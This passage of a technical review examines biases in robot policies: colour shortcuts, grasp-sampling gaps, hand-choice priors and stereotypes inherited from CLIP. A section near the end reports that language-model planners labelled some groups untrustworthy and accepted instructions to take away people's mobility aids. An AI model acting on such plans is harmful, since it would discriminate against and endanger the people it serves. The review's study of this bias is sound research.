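In each test, Qi and colleagues create the correlation themselves and make it perfect. The scores therefore measure which factor a policy relies on when either one would be enough. They don't measure how strongly colour and object type are correlated in Open X-Embodiment or any other dataset. A policy fine-tuned on cups and stars in every colour might show little of this preference, because colour alone would no longer identify the right object.

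*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) used the same design in earlier work on image classifiers, with training images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. On DSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, all three types of network tested relied on colour by far the most. A preference for colour can therefore arise without robot data, but this result doesn't show how strong the preference would be in a robot policy.

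The FDR also resembles a well-known measure of whether classifiers go by shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2019, using images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. It is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue, and the FDR is twice a share of this kind, minus one. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) cautions that such tests show which cue prevails when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network can encode one cue and still answer according to the other.

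The same caution applies to the request for the blue cup. A policy that sends the arm to the blue star may still be able to tell stars from cups. Putting a blue cup next to the blue star and repeating the request would test this. If the arm takes the cup, the policy can use object type when both objects are the same colour.

Qi and colleagues can separate colour from object type more cleanly than the image tests separate shape from texture, because a simulator can repaint a star without changing anything else about it. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes how the software that produces the mixed images for those tests separates the two cues imperfectly.

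A policy can also be sensitive to colour when no other cue competes with it. In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had robots grasp one object in 141 colours. For π0, success varied across colours by 38% of its average, compared with 85% across camera positions. The robots they tested did best with strongly saturated colours. The experiment measured whether a grasp succeeded, not which of two objects the arm went for. The training demonstrations for π0 didn't vary the colour, so most of the test colours were new to it in this task.

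### Why colour leads and size trails

Qi and colleagues suggest that colour prevails because it is a salient, low-level cue that vision networks capture reliably. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proposes a more specific explanation, that networks learn the features that account for most of the variation in the raw images early in training. In its example, most digits from 0 to 4 are red, most from 5 to 9 are green, and colour explains more of the variation between images than shape does.

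On a robot's table the target covers only a small part of the picture, so its colour explains little of the variation in the image. Colour may still explain more than shape does, because repainting a cup changes every pixel that shows it, whereas replacing it with a star of the same colour mainly changes the pixels near the outline. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour the features they can extract most easily, but nobody has yet tested the mechanism in these policies.

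Size may rank last partly because of the words that Qi and colleagues chose, which are "small", "smaller", "smallest", "large", "larger" and "largest". Unlike "blue", "smaller" describes an object only in relation to others. In the test of colour against size, the training data pair blue with "smaller" and green with "smallest". When only two cubes are on the table, "smaller" and "smallest" describe the same cube, whereas "blue" and "green" never do. Colour therefore gives the policy a clearer difference to learn from than size does.

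The DSprites results support this reading. When the experimenters left colour out, the networks relied on the shapes' scale instead, so size is not inherently hard for a network to use. But those networks classified single images and didn't have to interpret comparative words.

Size words are also rare in robot data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes a robot model that reliably picked out objects by type, colour, position and shape but was less consistent with size. Only 0.96% of its training instructions mention size. Rarity can't fully explain this, because the model handled shape well even though only 0.67% of the instructions mention it. Judging size usually requires a comparison, whereas shape is visible on the object itself.

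### When "red" means "down"

A policy can respond strongly to a colour word without using the object's colour. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* demonstrates this with a simulated coffee-making task in which the arm must take one of two objects, placed one above the other. In training, the red object was the lower one, so the word "red" went with a downward movement. In the test, the red object was on top. The arm had already practised reaching both positions, so a wrong choice would not be due to a missing skill.

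GR00T-N1.6 grasped the correct object in 5% of trials, whether the instruction named the red object or the blue one. Guessing would give 50%. A policy that ignored the instruction and always took the same object would succeed on one colour and fail on the other, so failing on both means the colour words affected where the arm went. The policy treated them as directions, moving the arm down for "red" and up for "blue". When the instruction said "top" or "bottom" instead, it grasped the correct object every time.

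This is also an instruction shortcut, but it is triggered by an adjective instead of the object's name, as in the earlier cases. It formed even though GR00T-N1.6's vision and language networks were frozen during fine-tuning, and only the parts that connect them to the movements were trained. The frozen networks still linked the word "red" to red things, but the newly trained parts had learned to use the word in another way.

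The other two models made different errors. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction. Its success rate was 100% for "top" and 95% for "red", but 30% for "bottom" and 45% for "blue". π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% and often stopped early. The proposed explanation is that the instruction pulled the arm down while the image pulled it up, and the two effects cancelled out. This is untested and fits poorly with π0.5's design, since flow matching can represent two alternative movements without averaging them.

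### Look-alikes

A wrong pick that shares the target's colour does not always indicate a preference for colour. Wilcox and colleagues recorded which object a policy picked up when it completed the wrong task in MESA, their simulated benchmark, and used a confusion matrix to compare the objects requested with those taken. π0.5's errors were concentrated in a few pairs of objects, mostly ones that look alike. For example, it often took an apple when asked for a tomato, and it also mixed up peaches and apples.

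π0.5 still completed the four tomato tasks in the benchmark's standard suite in 86% to 96% of attempts, so "often" is relative here. A diffusion policy without a pretrained vision-language model spread its errors more evenly, as if it were picking up objects at random. It had fewer recorded mix-ups overall only because the matrix counts a mix-up when a policy completes the wrong task, and this policy rarely completed any task.

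Dataset bias is an unlikely cause of the confusion between apples and tomatoes. Every demonstration in MESA has its own set of surrounding objects, so the policy can't rely on a fixed pairing between target and surroundings to choose what to pick. The training set has four tasks with a tomato as the target and one with an apple, and each task has the same number of demonstrations. If the policy favoured the most common target in training, it would pick tomatoes in place of apples. Wilcox and colleagues attribute the errors to visual similarity, and the counts fit that explanation.

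An apple and a tomato are similar in colour, shape and size, so confusing them doesn't show which feature misled the policy. The cause is clearer when two objects share only one feature. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that π0.5 reached for a yellow lotion bottle when instructed to pick a yellow lemon. A bottle hardly looks like a lemon, so colour probably caused the error. In 15 of the 18 failures examined, the object the arm lifted shared a conspicuous feature with the target, such as colour or shape.

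These errors are useful evidence alongside Qi and colleagues' test because they occurred without a planted conflict between two features. But the benchmark deliberately surrounds the target with objects that share features with it. If most of the available objects shared a feature with the target, an arm that picked among them at random would also make many of these errors. The 15 cases also mix colour with other features, so they can't confirm that colour is the strongest influence.

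*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a similar test in which a red block replaced a red apple. The policies frequently grasped the block, though π0.5 did not grasp it in 85% of trials. The block was exactly where the apple had been, so a policy that grasped it may have been responding to its colour or reaching for a familiar position. Moving the block would distinguish these explanations.

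An equivalent check for the apple and the tomato would be to use a green apple. If the arm stopped confusing it with the tomato, colour was responsible. If the errors continued, the policy was probably relying on the round shape or the similar size. The remedy would also depend on the cause. A policy that can't tell two objects apart needs a clearer view of them or more practice with both, while one that can tell them apart but chooses by colour needs demonstrations in which colour alone doesn't identify the target.

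## Grasp point, approach direction and choice of hand

Even when a robot reaches for the right object, its training data can influence where the gripper closes, from which direction it approaches and, if the robot has two arms, which hand it uses. For networks that only propose grasps, much of this influence comes from the software that generated the training examples, because it determines which grasps the network is trained on.

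### How a grasp dataset is made

Developers usually generate grasps automatically from three-dimensional models of objects. *GraspFactory* (Srinivas, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. For each object, the software picks points on the surface and casts three rays from each point, within a narrow cone around the line perpendicular to the surface. It looks for places where a ray meets a surface that faces the opposite way. Two fingers pressing on such a pair of points push directly against each other and hold the object firmly, which roboticists call an antipodal grasp. The software places the gripper on each pair in four orientations, 90° apart, and discards those in which the fingers would collide with the object.

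Srinivas and colleagues started with 391 million candidate grasps for 33,710 objects and one of two grippers. They grouped similar candidates, selected up to 5,000 per object and tested them in a simulator, where the gripper closed on the object, moved up and down and rotated. The object stayed between the fingers in 97 million of 164 million tests. A network can then be trained on the grasps, labelled with the results, to generate new grasps or score candidates.

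Keeping only the grasps that hold skews the dataset towards easier ones, much as discarding failed demonstrations does. The sampling rule can also bias the dataset before any grasp is tested, by leaving out whole regions of possible grasps. Grasps in those regions never enter the dataset, however well they would hold, because the simulator only accepts or rejects the grasps that the sampler generates. A network that generates grasps learns to reproduce the ones in its training data, so it will rarely produce the missing ones. A network that scores grasps has no examples from those regions, good or bad, and has to extrapolate from the nearest ones it was trained on.

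### The grasps that samplers miss

Eppner, Mousavian and Fox (2019), in *A Billion Ways to Grasp*, measured how much different samplers leave out. To build a comparison set of all the ways to hold an object, they laid a grid over the possible gripper poses around 21 household objects, with 5 mm between positions and 7.5° between orientations. This gave about 317 billion poses, of which only about 1 billion had part of the object between the fingers without a collision. They simulated those on 100 graphics processors for six weeks, closing the gripper and shaking the object, and about 156 million held. A real arm then carried out 25 of the more robust grasps, and 22 succeeded.

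With this reference set $R$, Eppner and colleagues could calculate the coverage of any set of sampled grasps $X$:

$$\text{coverage}(X,R)=\frac{\big|\{g\in R:\ \min_{x\in X}\rho(g,x)\le\epsilon\}\big|}{|R|}$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance between two grasps, with a 1 mm shift counted the same as a 1° rotation. Coverage is the share of reference grasps that have a sampled grasp within distance $\epsilon$. Since the choice of $\epsilon$ can change how samplers rank, they also used a measure based on the average distance to the nearest sampled grasp. Precision is the share of sampled grasps that hold, and it measures a sampler's efficiency.

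One comparison covered six schemes for sampling grasps. Uniform sampling ignores the object's shape. Approach-based schemes choose a point on the surface and position the gripper relative to the normal there. Antipodal schemes choose a first contact point, cast a ray within a set angle of the normal there, and choose the second contact point along that ray.

| Scheme | Rule | Precision | Coverage after 3 million samples |
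|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any position and orientation | 26% | Complete |
| Approach, wide cone | Approaches up to 90° from the normal | 36% | Second best |
| Approach, free orientation | Position along the normal, any orientation | 29% | Lower |
| Approach, along the normal | Straight towards the surface | 49% | Worst |
| Antipodal, 30° | Ray within 30° of the normal | 75% | About 68% to 75% |
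| Antipodal, 90° | Ray within 90° of the normal | 42% | About 68% to 75% |

The antipodal scheme with the 30° limit found good grasps fastest and had the best coverage for the first 100,000 samples. After that, more samples mostly repeated the kinds of grasp it had already found. It missed the rim of a meat can and approaches towards the edges of a box, a bowl and a scissor blade. This matters because a robot may have to take a bowl by the rim if the bowl is wider than the gripper can open.

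The missing grasps included robust ones as well as fragile ones. When Eppner and colleagues counted only grasps that still hold if the gripper is slightly displaced, the ranking of the samplers stayed the same. Some of the gap may exist because the approach-based schemes varied how deep the object sat between the fingers, while the antipodal schemes kept this depth fixed.

### What later datasets changed

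Antipodal sampling is still the usual choice. *DG16M* (2025), a dataset for two-arm grasping, calls it a standard technique and warns of bias only in approach-based sampling. *A Framework for Joint Grasp and Motion Planning in Confined Spaces* (2025) adopts it as the most effective way to cover large parts of the grasp space. The 2019 comparison supports this only for small samples, since the wide-cone approach scheme covered more with larger ones. *GraspGen-X* (2026) extends antipodal sampling to three-fingered grippers and acknowledges that the resulting grasps vary less than those of a dexterous hand.

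Srinivas and colleagues changed the objects instead of the sampler, taking mechanical parts and other shapes from a large collection of engineering models because earlier datasets covered only a few kinds of object. They trained the same network separately on their data and on ACRONYM, an earlier dataset. The network trained on the new data succeeded with 75% of its grasps on held-out objects from the same collection and 59% on held-out ACRONYM objects. The network trained on ACRONYM succeeded with 8% and 57% on the same two test sets. Training on more varied shapes therefore greatly improved grasping of unfamiliar parts without reducing success on ACRONYM objects.

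These success rates don't show which grasps the network never proposes. As evidence of coverage, Srinivas and colleagues rely on plots of successful gripper positions around four objects, and they say these positions fill the whole space around the objects. The plots don't show which way the gripper faces, so they can't rule out gaps like those at the meat can's rim. Srinivas and colleagues' angle limit is also at least as strict as the one in the narrower antipodal scheme of 2019.

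*GraspGen* (2025), with 53.1 million grasps of 8,515 objects, evaluates networks by plotting precision against coverage, which penalises a network that repeats a few safe grasps. But coverage is measured only against a reference set of grasps. If those come from the same sampler as the training data, a network can score perfectly and still miss every grasp the sampler missed.

The labels also don't record what a person would do with the object next. A grasp on a mug's handle and one on its wall both count as successes if they hold, so training on these labels doesn't teach a network to prefer the handle when the user wants to pour. *SAGP* (2026) adds this information after sampling grasps. It samples 5,000 pairs of points, keeps up to 200 antipodal grasps that the arm can reach, and re-ranks them by meaning. The re-ranking can favour a handle over a blade, but it can't recover a grasp that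 the sampler left out.

### Coming straight down

Many earlier grasp networks could produce only one approach direction, because datasets such as Cornell represent grasps as image rectangles, which record no tilt. With the camera overhead, the gripper always comes straight down. More training data can't change this, because the output format can't express a grasp from the side.

Dex-Net 2.0 had the same restriction. Its cameras were within 5.7° of vertical and 65 to 75 cm from the object, and its grasps were within 5° of vertical. In *VGQ-CNN*, Konrad, McDonald and Villing (2022) widened these ranges to allow cameras up to 70° from vertical at 40 to 110 cm, and grasps at any angle from vertical to horizontal. They reused the original antipodal contact points and rotated the gripper around the line between them. Since the contacts stay in place, the quality score changes only if the rotated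 gripper hits the table or the object.

Only 6% of Konrad and colleagues' new grasps were good, compared with 19% in Dex-Net 2.0, because low approaches hit the table more often. If the good grasps had remained concentrated at steep angles, a network could have learned to predict a grasp's quality more from its angle to the table and less from the object's shape. Konrad and colleagues removed examples to even out the share of good grasps across angles and to balance the number of examples across camera and approach angles. This reduced the dataset from 131 million grasps to about 7 million.

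Konrad and colleagues scored the networks by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good grasps and on bad ones. Their network reached 82.1% on the wide range of views and approaches. On a test set restricted to overhead cameras and vertical grasps, it reached 75.2%, while the network trained only for that case reached 76.7%. Wider sampling thus lowered accuracy on the restricted set by about 1.5 percentage points but let one network handle views and grasps that the overhead-only network couldn't. They didn't test it on a robot, so they showed a gain only in judging grasps, not in picking objects up. The wider range still excludes cameras at or below table height and grasps from behind the object as the camera sees it.

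A learned preference for vertical grasps can reflect their practical advantages rather than a flaw in the data. In *Learning to Generate 6-DoF Grasp Poses with Reachability Awareness*, Lou, Yang and Choi (2019) sampled approach directions uniformly from the whole upper hemisphere and had a simulated robot try them on eight simple shapes. The system still learned to choose more vertical approaches. They attribute this to such approaches being generally more stable and easier to reach in their set-up. The system could also use other directions, as when it picked up an object from under a chair, where a gripper coming straight down would have hit the seat.

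On a large bottle, the same system tended to grasp the neck or the cap. The network's input covered only a 10 cm cube around each candidate grasp, and its training shapes were small enough to fit inside. The bottle's neck looked more like those shapes than its body did. Larger training objects and a larger cube might have changed this preference, but sampling more grasps on the same eight shapes probably would not have.

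### Grasps in demonstrations

Policies that imitate demonstrations don't depend on a grasp sampler, but their data may be just as narrow. Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) say in *GraspLDP* that grasps in open demonstration datasets commonly cluster around simple top-down ones and that this strongly limits policies. The claim is plausible, since approaching from above keeps the gripper clear of the table, but they give no figures for how common such grasps are.

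To get more variety, they generated 12,000 demonstrations of 20 objects in LIBERO's simulator. They took grasps from GraspNet's dense labels, removed near-duplicates so the rest would not cluster in one region, and computed a motion to each remaining grasp. As usual, they kept only the successful attempts.

At test time, their policy also uses a pretrained grasp detector, which proposes a target grasp that guides the policy's movements. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 80.3% of attempts with familiar objects in familiar poses and 58.2% with new objects. Diffusion Policy, trained on the same demonstrations but without a detector, succeeded in 62.8% and 11.4%, respectively.

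Because both policies learned from the same varied grasps, the difference comes from the detector and how the policy uses it. Xiang and colleagues didn't train a policy on top-down grasps alone, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wider sampling. Diffusion Policy's 11.4% suggests that varied grasps of 20 objects are not enough to teach a policy to hold new ones. On a real arm, the detector AnyGrasp averaged 79.7% without a learned policy, about the same as the combined system's 78.7%. The combined system did better in clutter, where 82.8% of its grasps succeeded, compared with 70.1% of AnyGrasp's.

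The combined system is also designed to choose, from the 30 highest-scoring candidates, the grasp closest to the gripper's current pose, so it may hold the same object differently depending on where the arm starts. Picking a candidate at random instead lowered the success rate with familiar objects and poses from 80.3% to 72.0%. In a two-armed robot, a learned dependence on the starting pose can send the wrong hand.

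### Which hand reaches for the apple

Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, studied hand choice with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot had to pick up an apple with either hand and put it on a plate. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.5, a successor to NVIDIA's GR00T N1, on demonstrations that people recorded by controlling the robot.

The first dataset had 306 demonstrations and two starting poses. The robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left, in the other when it was on the right, and in either when it was in the centre. The starting pose therefore largely predicted which hand to use. In preliminary tests, the policy tended to choose its hand by the pose instead of responding consistently to the apple's position.

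Jung and Park then recorded a second dataset with eight starting poses. For each pose they collected 19 demonstrations with the apple on the left and 19 with it on the right, 304 in total. Across six test poses, average success rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy with only a head camera, and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one that also had wrist cameras. The two datasets were nearly the same size, so the improvement came from the composition of the data.

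However, the new dataset has more poses than the old one, and each pose occurs equally often with the apple on either side. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, which would require a comparison using two poses, each recorded with the apple on both sides. Xing and colleagues' test with ten camera angles, one per task, suggests that extra variety alone would not have been enough. The gain was measured in completed tasks, so part of it may come from better reaching rather than a better choice of hand.

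To measure the choice of hand directly, Jung and Park compared how much movement the policy commanded on each side during the first 120 steps. They adjusted for joints that normally move more than others and combined the right side's activity $A_R$ and the left side's $A_L$ into one score:

$$H=\frac{A_R-A_L}{A_R+A_L}$$

A positive score $H$ means the right side moves more. If $H$ averages 0.4 with the apple on the right and −0.2 with it on the left, the mean, 0.1, is the policy's bias towards the right hand regardless of the apple's position. Half the difference, 0.3, measures how strongly the policy responds to that position. If the averages were 0.4 and 0.2, the policy would favour the right hand in both cases, with a bias of 0.3 and a response of only 0.1.

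Nine policies, trained with different combinations of data and cameras, each made 20 attempts from each of 17 starting poses. Success depended heavily on the combination of policy and pose. From one pose, it ranged from 15% to 95% across policies. Another pose, taken from an older demonstration with the apple on the right, produced a strong bias towards the right hand. Adding wrist cameras raised success across all poses from 61.5% to 76.8%, but at this pose it increased the bias from 0.12 to 0.25 and lowered success from 85% to 60%.

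### Two joints that switch the hand

To find the cause, Jung and Park compared this pose with a similar one that didn't produce the bias. The poses differed mainly in two joints of the right arm. Jung and Park swapped the values of those joints and left the rest of the body unchanged, with the apple on the left in every attempt. As a control, they swapped the values of two joints that differed less.

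| Starting pose | Change | Attempts with the right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | 7 of 8 |
| Biased | One of the two joints | 3 of 10 |
| Biased | Both joints | 0 of 4 |
| Biased | Control joints | 9 of 9 |
| Unbiased | None | 0 of 12 |
| Unbiased | Both joints | 7 of 7 |
| Unbiased | Control joints | 0 of 12 |

The swap eliminated the wrong choice of hand at one pose and caused it at the other. The samples are small, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The camera images also affected the choice. Blanking the right wrist camera at the biased pose reduced right-hand attempts from 97.1% to 40.5%, while blanking the left one reduced them only to 88.2%.

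The policy in this test was trained on the second dataset, in which each starting pose occurred equally often with both sides, so the pairing in the first dataset can't explain the bias. One possible cause resembles the copycat problem, in which a policy continues whatever movement it seems to have begun. In the demonstrations, certain joint values in the right arm occur once a reach with that arm has started, and the right hand is then used for the rest of the demonstration. A starting pose with similar values could therefore trigger the rest of the reach. Balancing the first frames of the demonstrations wouldn't remove this correlation, but nobody has tested this explanation here.

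Balanced starting poses also helped less when they made up little of the training mixture. One policy learned from the second dataset and 13 real-robot tasks, so the balanced demonstrations were only 4.6% of its data. It used the left hand in 11 of 13 attempts with the apple on the right when it started from one of that dataset's eight poses. Replacing four joint values reduced left-hand use to 1 of 9 attempts.

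Adding other tasks generally lowered success for the policies with only a head camera, from 61.5% to 40.3% with seven additional picking tasks and to 32.6% with all 13. Average success returned to 61.5% when Jung and Park sampled the apple task more often, raising its share in the seven-task mixture from 9.4% to 45.5%, but success at the biased pose stayed at 20%. The robot hesitated less between its hands but reached across with the wrong one more often.

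Adding demonstrations near a weak pose worked better. From one pose, a policy's success rate rose from 30% (6 of 20 attempts) to 75% (15 of 20) after Jung and Park added two starting poses on either side of it. They recommend pairing every starting pose with several target positions, covering the poses where a policy fails and keeping enough data from the target task in a mixed dataset. Their evidence comes from one task, one robot and one family of policies.

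The operators' handedness could also bias a policy toward one hand, but Jung and Park don't report which hand their operators favoured. Right-handedness alone could not explain their results, because the policies overused the right hand from one starting pose and the left hand from another.

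## Biases inherited from pretrained vision and language models

Developers often build robot policies on networks pretrained on captioned web images, and associations in those captions can influence which object the robot picks. A robot may therefore respond in a biased way to a word such as "doctor" even if none of its demonstrations involved a doctor.

### From web captions to a pick

CLIP, a network that OpenAI published in 2021, converts an image into one vector and a sentence into another. OpenAI trained it on captioned images from the web to bring each image's vector close to its caption's. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the image vector $i$ and the text vector $t$:

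$$\cos(i,t)=\frac{i\cdot t}{\lVert i\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a word's vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If web captions use "doctor" more often for pictures of men, a model trained on those captions may give a man's portrait a higher score for that word than a woman's, even when neither picture gives any sign of an occupation.

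Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, measured such associations with 18,000 synthetic portraits that varied independently in race, gender, age, smile, lighting and pose. They compared each portrait's similarity to a description such as "a photo of a friendly person" with its similarity to "a photo of a person". The difference isolates the adjective's effect. Race, gender and age all affected this difference, and the most extreme values were for Black women.

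Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Scores also varied more between different faces in the same demographic group than between versions of one face altered to represent different groups. A test with few faces or uneven lighting could therefore make a difference between photographs look like a difference between groups.

*CLIPort* (Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox, 2021) describes a robot system that uses CLIP. The system receives a command and an overhead image with colour and depth. One stream of network layers, trained from scratch, processes the colour and depth. A second stream combines CLIP's image features with CLIP's encoding of the command, while CLIP's weights stay fixed. Together, the streams score each point in the image, and the arm picks at the highest-scoring one.

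The layers that follow CLIP learned from demonstrations how to turn its features into a pick, and they produce some output even for a word that no demonstration included. They can amplify or weaken an association that CLIP learned from web captions, or add a bias toward certain colours or levels of brightness. The arm may therefore pick an object other than the one with the highest cosine similarity to the instruction.

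### Blocks with faces

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested this system in simulation, using the pretrained model its developers had released. They covered cubes with passport-style photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 participants had classified their own race and sex. In each trial, two cubes showing people from different groups stood at random positions, and the robot received a command of the form "pack the doctor block in the brown box". The robot could take up to three actions, so it could pack both cubes, one or neither.

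The 62 commands covered occupations, colours, racial and religious identities, judgements such as "good" and "criminal", and slurs. The simulated suction gripper could hold any object, so differences in grasping difficulty can't explain the results. Hundt and colleagues gave the photographs randomly coloured backgrounds so that a command such as "pack the white block" would not match a white background.

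Over 1.3 million trials, the robot packed 48.8% of the cubes showing men and 41.6% of those showing women. The table gives each group's overall rate, then its rate under particular commands as a percentage of the rate for White men under the same command.

| Group | All commands | "block" | "person block" | "doctor block" | "homemaker block" | "criminal block" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 49.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
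| Asian men | 49.1% | 104 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 94 |
| Latino men | 48.6% | 99 | 94 | 99 | 104 | 99 |
| Black men | 46.5% | 97 | 88 | 94 | 99 | 106 |
| White women | 44.5% | 96 | 79 | 84 | 92 | 89 |
| Asian women | 43.5% | 92 | 76 | 83 | 93 | 103 |
| Latina women | 40.8% | 87 | 73 | 80 | 97 | 81 |
| Black women | 37.5% | 80 | 69 | 78 | 100 | 81 |

Part of the gap appears even under "pack the block", a command that doesn't describe a person. The robot packed cubes showing Black women at 80% of the rate for cubes showing White men, so some of its preference depends on how the photographs look rather than on a stereotype attached to a word. Hundt and colleagues attribute the discrimination to CLIP, but they audited only one system and did not compare it with a version that lacked CLIP. The later layers may also contribute, for instance by responding less to darker images.

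In Hausladen and colleagues' test, CLIP matched the neutral description "a photo of a person" least strongly to Black men and most strongly to Asian women. The robot's ranking was different, with Black women last and Asian men among the first. The two studies used different faces, so the mismatch doesn't rule out CLIP as the cause, but it suggests that CLIP's similarity scores alone aren't enough to predict what the arm will pick.

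The wording of the command also affected the rates. Adding "person" lowered the relative rate for all four groups of women by a further 12 to 17 points. "Homemaker" raised it from 80 to 100 for Black women and from 87 to 97 for Latina women. With "doctor", the rate fell significantly for White and Asian women compared with "block", but barely changed for Black women. All four groups of women had higher rates relative to White men with "doctor" than with "person".

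The evidence is weaker for two of the stereotypes the paper highlights. The relative rate for Black men rose from 97 to 106 under "criminal", and for Latino men it rose from 99 to 104 under "janitor". Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and p = 0.11). These tests appear to use "block" as the baseline, because the results table includes a p-value for "person block" itself. The paper's text, however, names "person block" as the baseline.

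Across all commands, 27 of the 28 differences between pairs of groups were statistically significant, and Hundt and colleagues count any significant difference as a malignant stereotype. With so many trials, a gap of less than half a percentage point can be significant, so the size of a gap is more informative than its significance. The trials also reused the same 597 faces, so if the tests treated every trial as independent, they overstate how certain the results are for new faces. The gap of more than 11 points between Black women and White men is harder to dismiss because it is based on photographs of 104 Black women and 93 White men.

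### When the robot should decline

A photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so no choice between the cubes can be right. Hundt and colleagues call such commands physiognomic, after the discredited practice of reading character from appearance. They argue that the robot should sometimes decline to act. They suggest, as one option, an emergency stop, with the robot resuming other tasks only after the user completes a lesson on physiognomy. They consider the correct behaviour an open question that affected communities should help to answer.

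The robot did nothing in 33% of trials, which Hundt and colleagues count as successful refusals. They point out that an immobilised robot would score 100%. This shows that a robot can score well on task success by acting when it should not. But a robot can do nothing without recognising that a command is bad, and an immobilised robot would also ignore every legitimate request.

Declining the command makes sense for "criminal", but it wouldn't solve the problem with "pack the block", where both cubes fit the command and the robot still packs some groups' cubes less often. Developers would have to correct that unequal treatment.

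### Are face blocks too artificial?

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the 2022 experiment, in which a robot was asked to pack cubes covered in portraits, tested a small set of tasks far from those common in human-robot interaction.

The 2022 paper addresses this objection with examples of objects that carry human likenesses. A child may ask a toy robot for the "doctor" doll, and the robot may choose a doll depicting a Black woman less often. A warehouse robot may fail more often with products that show Black women on the packaging, and the warehouse may then charge more to handle those products manually. The audited system's own tests had already included household product boxes with faces on them.

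These examples make the effect plausible but don't show how large it would be. A shampoo bottle has a name, a logo and a familiar shape, any of which could help a robot find it despite a bias about the face. Measuring the effect would require packages that differ only in the face.

Hundt and colleagues also defend testing only in simulation, because in safety engineering a system that fails an early test shouldn't proceed until someone has found and corrected the cause. This is a sound reason to delay deployment, but it doesn't show that a physical robot would make the same choices at the same rates.

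### Language models that choose among people

Azeem and colleagues tested large language models on more typical tasks, including home assistance, rescue and decisions about a robot's facial expression or its distance from a person. Some robots use these models to plan actions that other software carries out. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied". The models also accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away people's mobility aids.

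These outputs could affect whom a robot helps and which objects it takes if it follows such a plan. The bias would enter through words about a person, whereas in the face-block experiment it could enter through the image. Balancing the photographs in a robot's training data would therefore not remove the bias that comes from words. The tests examined the models' outputs, so they show which instructions a planner might generate but don't measure how often a robot would carry them out.

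### Household goods from poorer regions

Geographic gaps in web images could also affect robots. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (de Vries et al., 2019) found that recognition systems did worse on household goods from poorer regions. If a network has learned "dish soap" mostly from pictures of plastic bottles, a robot that uses it may overlook a bar of soap that serves the same purpose.

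The 2019 study concerns recognition, not grasping, and bias may affect the two to different degrees. A network that proposes grasps from an object's three-dimensional shape may hold the bar securely once another component has found it. A thin bar may also be harder to pick up than a bottle regardless of what the network learned from the web, so a robot test would need to compare versions of the same product that are equally easy to hold.

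### What survives robot training

The system in the face-block experiment used CLIP unchanged, whereas developers of VLAs often continue to train the vision-language model on robot data. This extra training can weaken the link between words and objects, and may also weaken social associations. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) tested how much general knowledge seven VLAs can still use when they act.

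A simulated robot answers each question by placing a cube on one of two pictures, following an instruction such as "put the cube on the more smiling person". The test has 1,720 questions in 12 categories, and the robot answers each one twice, with the pictures swapped the second time. Random guessing would score 50% on average, and in most categories a score between about 44% and 56% could be chance. For comparison, Kachaev and colleagues asked ordinary vision-language models to say in text where the correct picture was. The table shows some of the results, including those for the models on which OpenVLA and π0 are based.

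| Model | Colour | Emotion | Celebrity | Clock time | Living things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic (OpenVLA's source) | 96% | 82% | 99% | 96% | 82% |
| OpenVLA | 89% | 48% | 50% | 49% | 52% |
| PaliGemma (π0's source) | 47% | 53% | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| π0 | 86% | 51% | 38% | 48% | 45% |
| Magma | 89% | 72% | 94% | 77% | 77% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | 91% | 63% | 68% | 52% | 56% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 90% | 53% | 52% | 49% | 58% |

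OpenVLA did nearly as well as its source model on colour but scored at chance in the other four categories. It could place the cube in the colour tasks, so poor motor control doesn't explain the failures. Kachaev and colleagues report that the source models generally outscored the VLAs built from them by 20 to 40 points.

Comparing π0 with PaliGemma can't show how much knowledge π0 lost, because PaliGemma probably couldn't handle the format of the questions. It scored at chance even on colour, where π0 reached 86%. Counting scores are also poor evidence of loss, because even the best vision-language model reached only 65%.

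A policy may also retain information that it doesn't use. Kachaev and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the correct picture from each layer's activity. For π0, average accuracy fell from 65.0% in the best layers of the vision-language part to 55.4% in the best layers of the action part, a loss of nearly two thirds of the accuracy above chance. For Magma, it fell only from 75.2% to 72.6%.

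Magma, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1 were trained on vision-language data alongside robot data, and on average they did better than the VLAs trained mainly on robot data. Magma accounts for much of this advantage, while InternVLA-M1 stayed near chance in most categories other than colour and shape. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the mixed training caused the advantage.

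None of these questions tests for stereotypes, but the results suggest how robot training might affect them. A policy that can't act on the difference between a smiling and an unsmiling face is less likely to act on a learned link between a face and the word "doctor". It might still favour some faces for their colour or brightness, since most of these VLAs still responded well to colour. Training that preserves more web knowledge could also preserve more stereotypes from the web.

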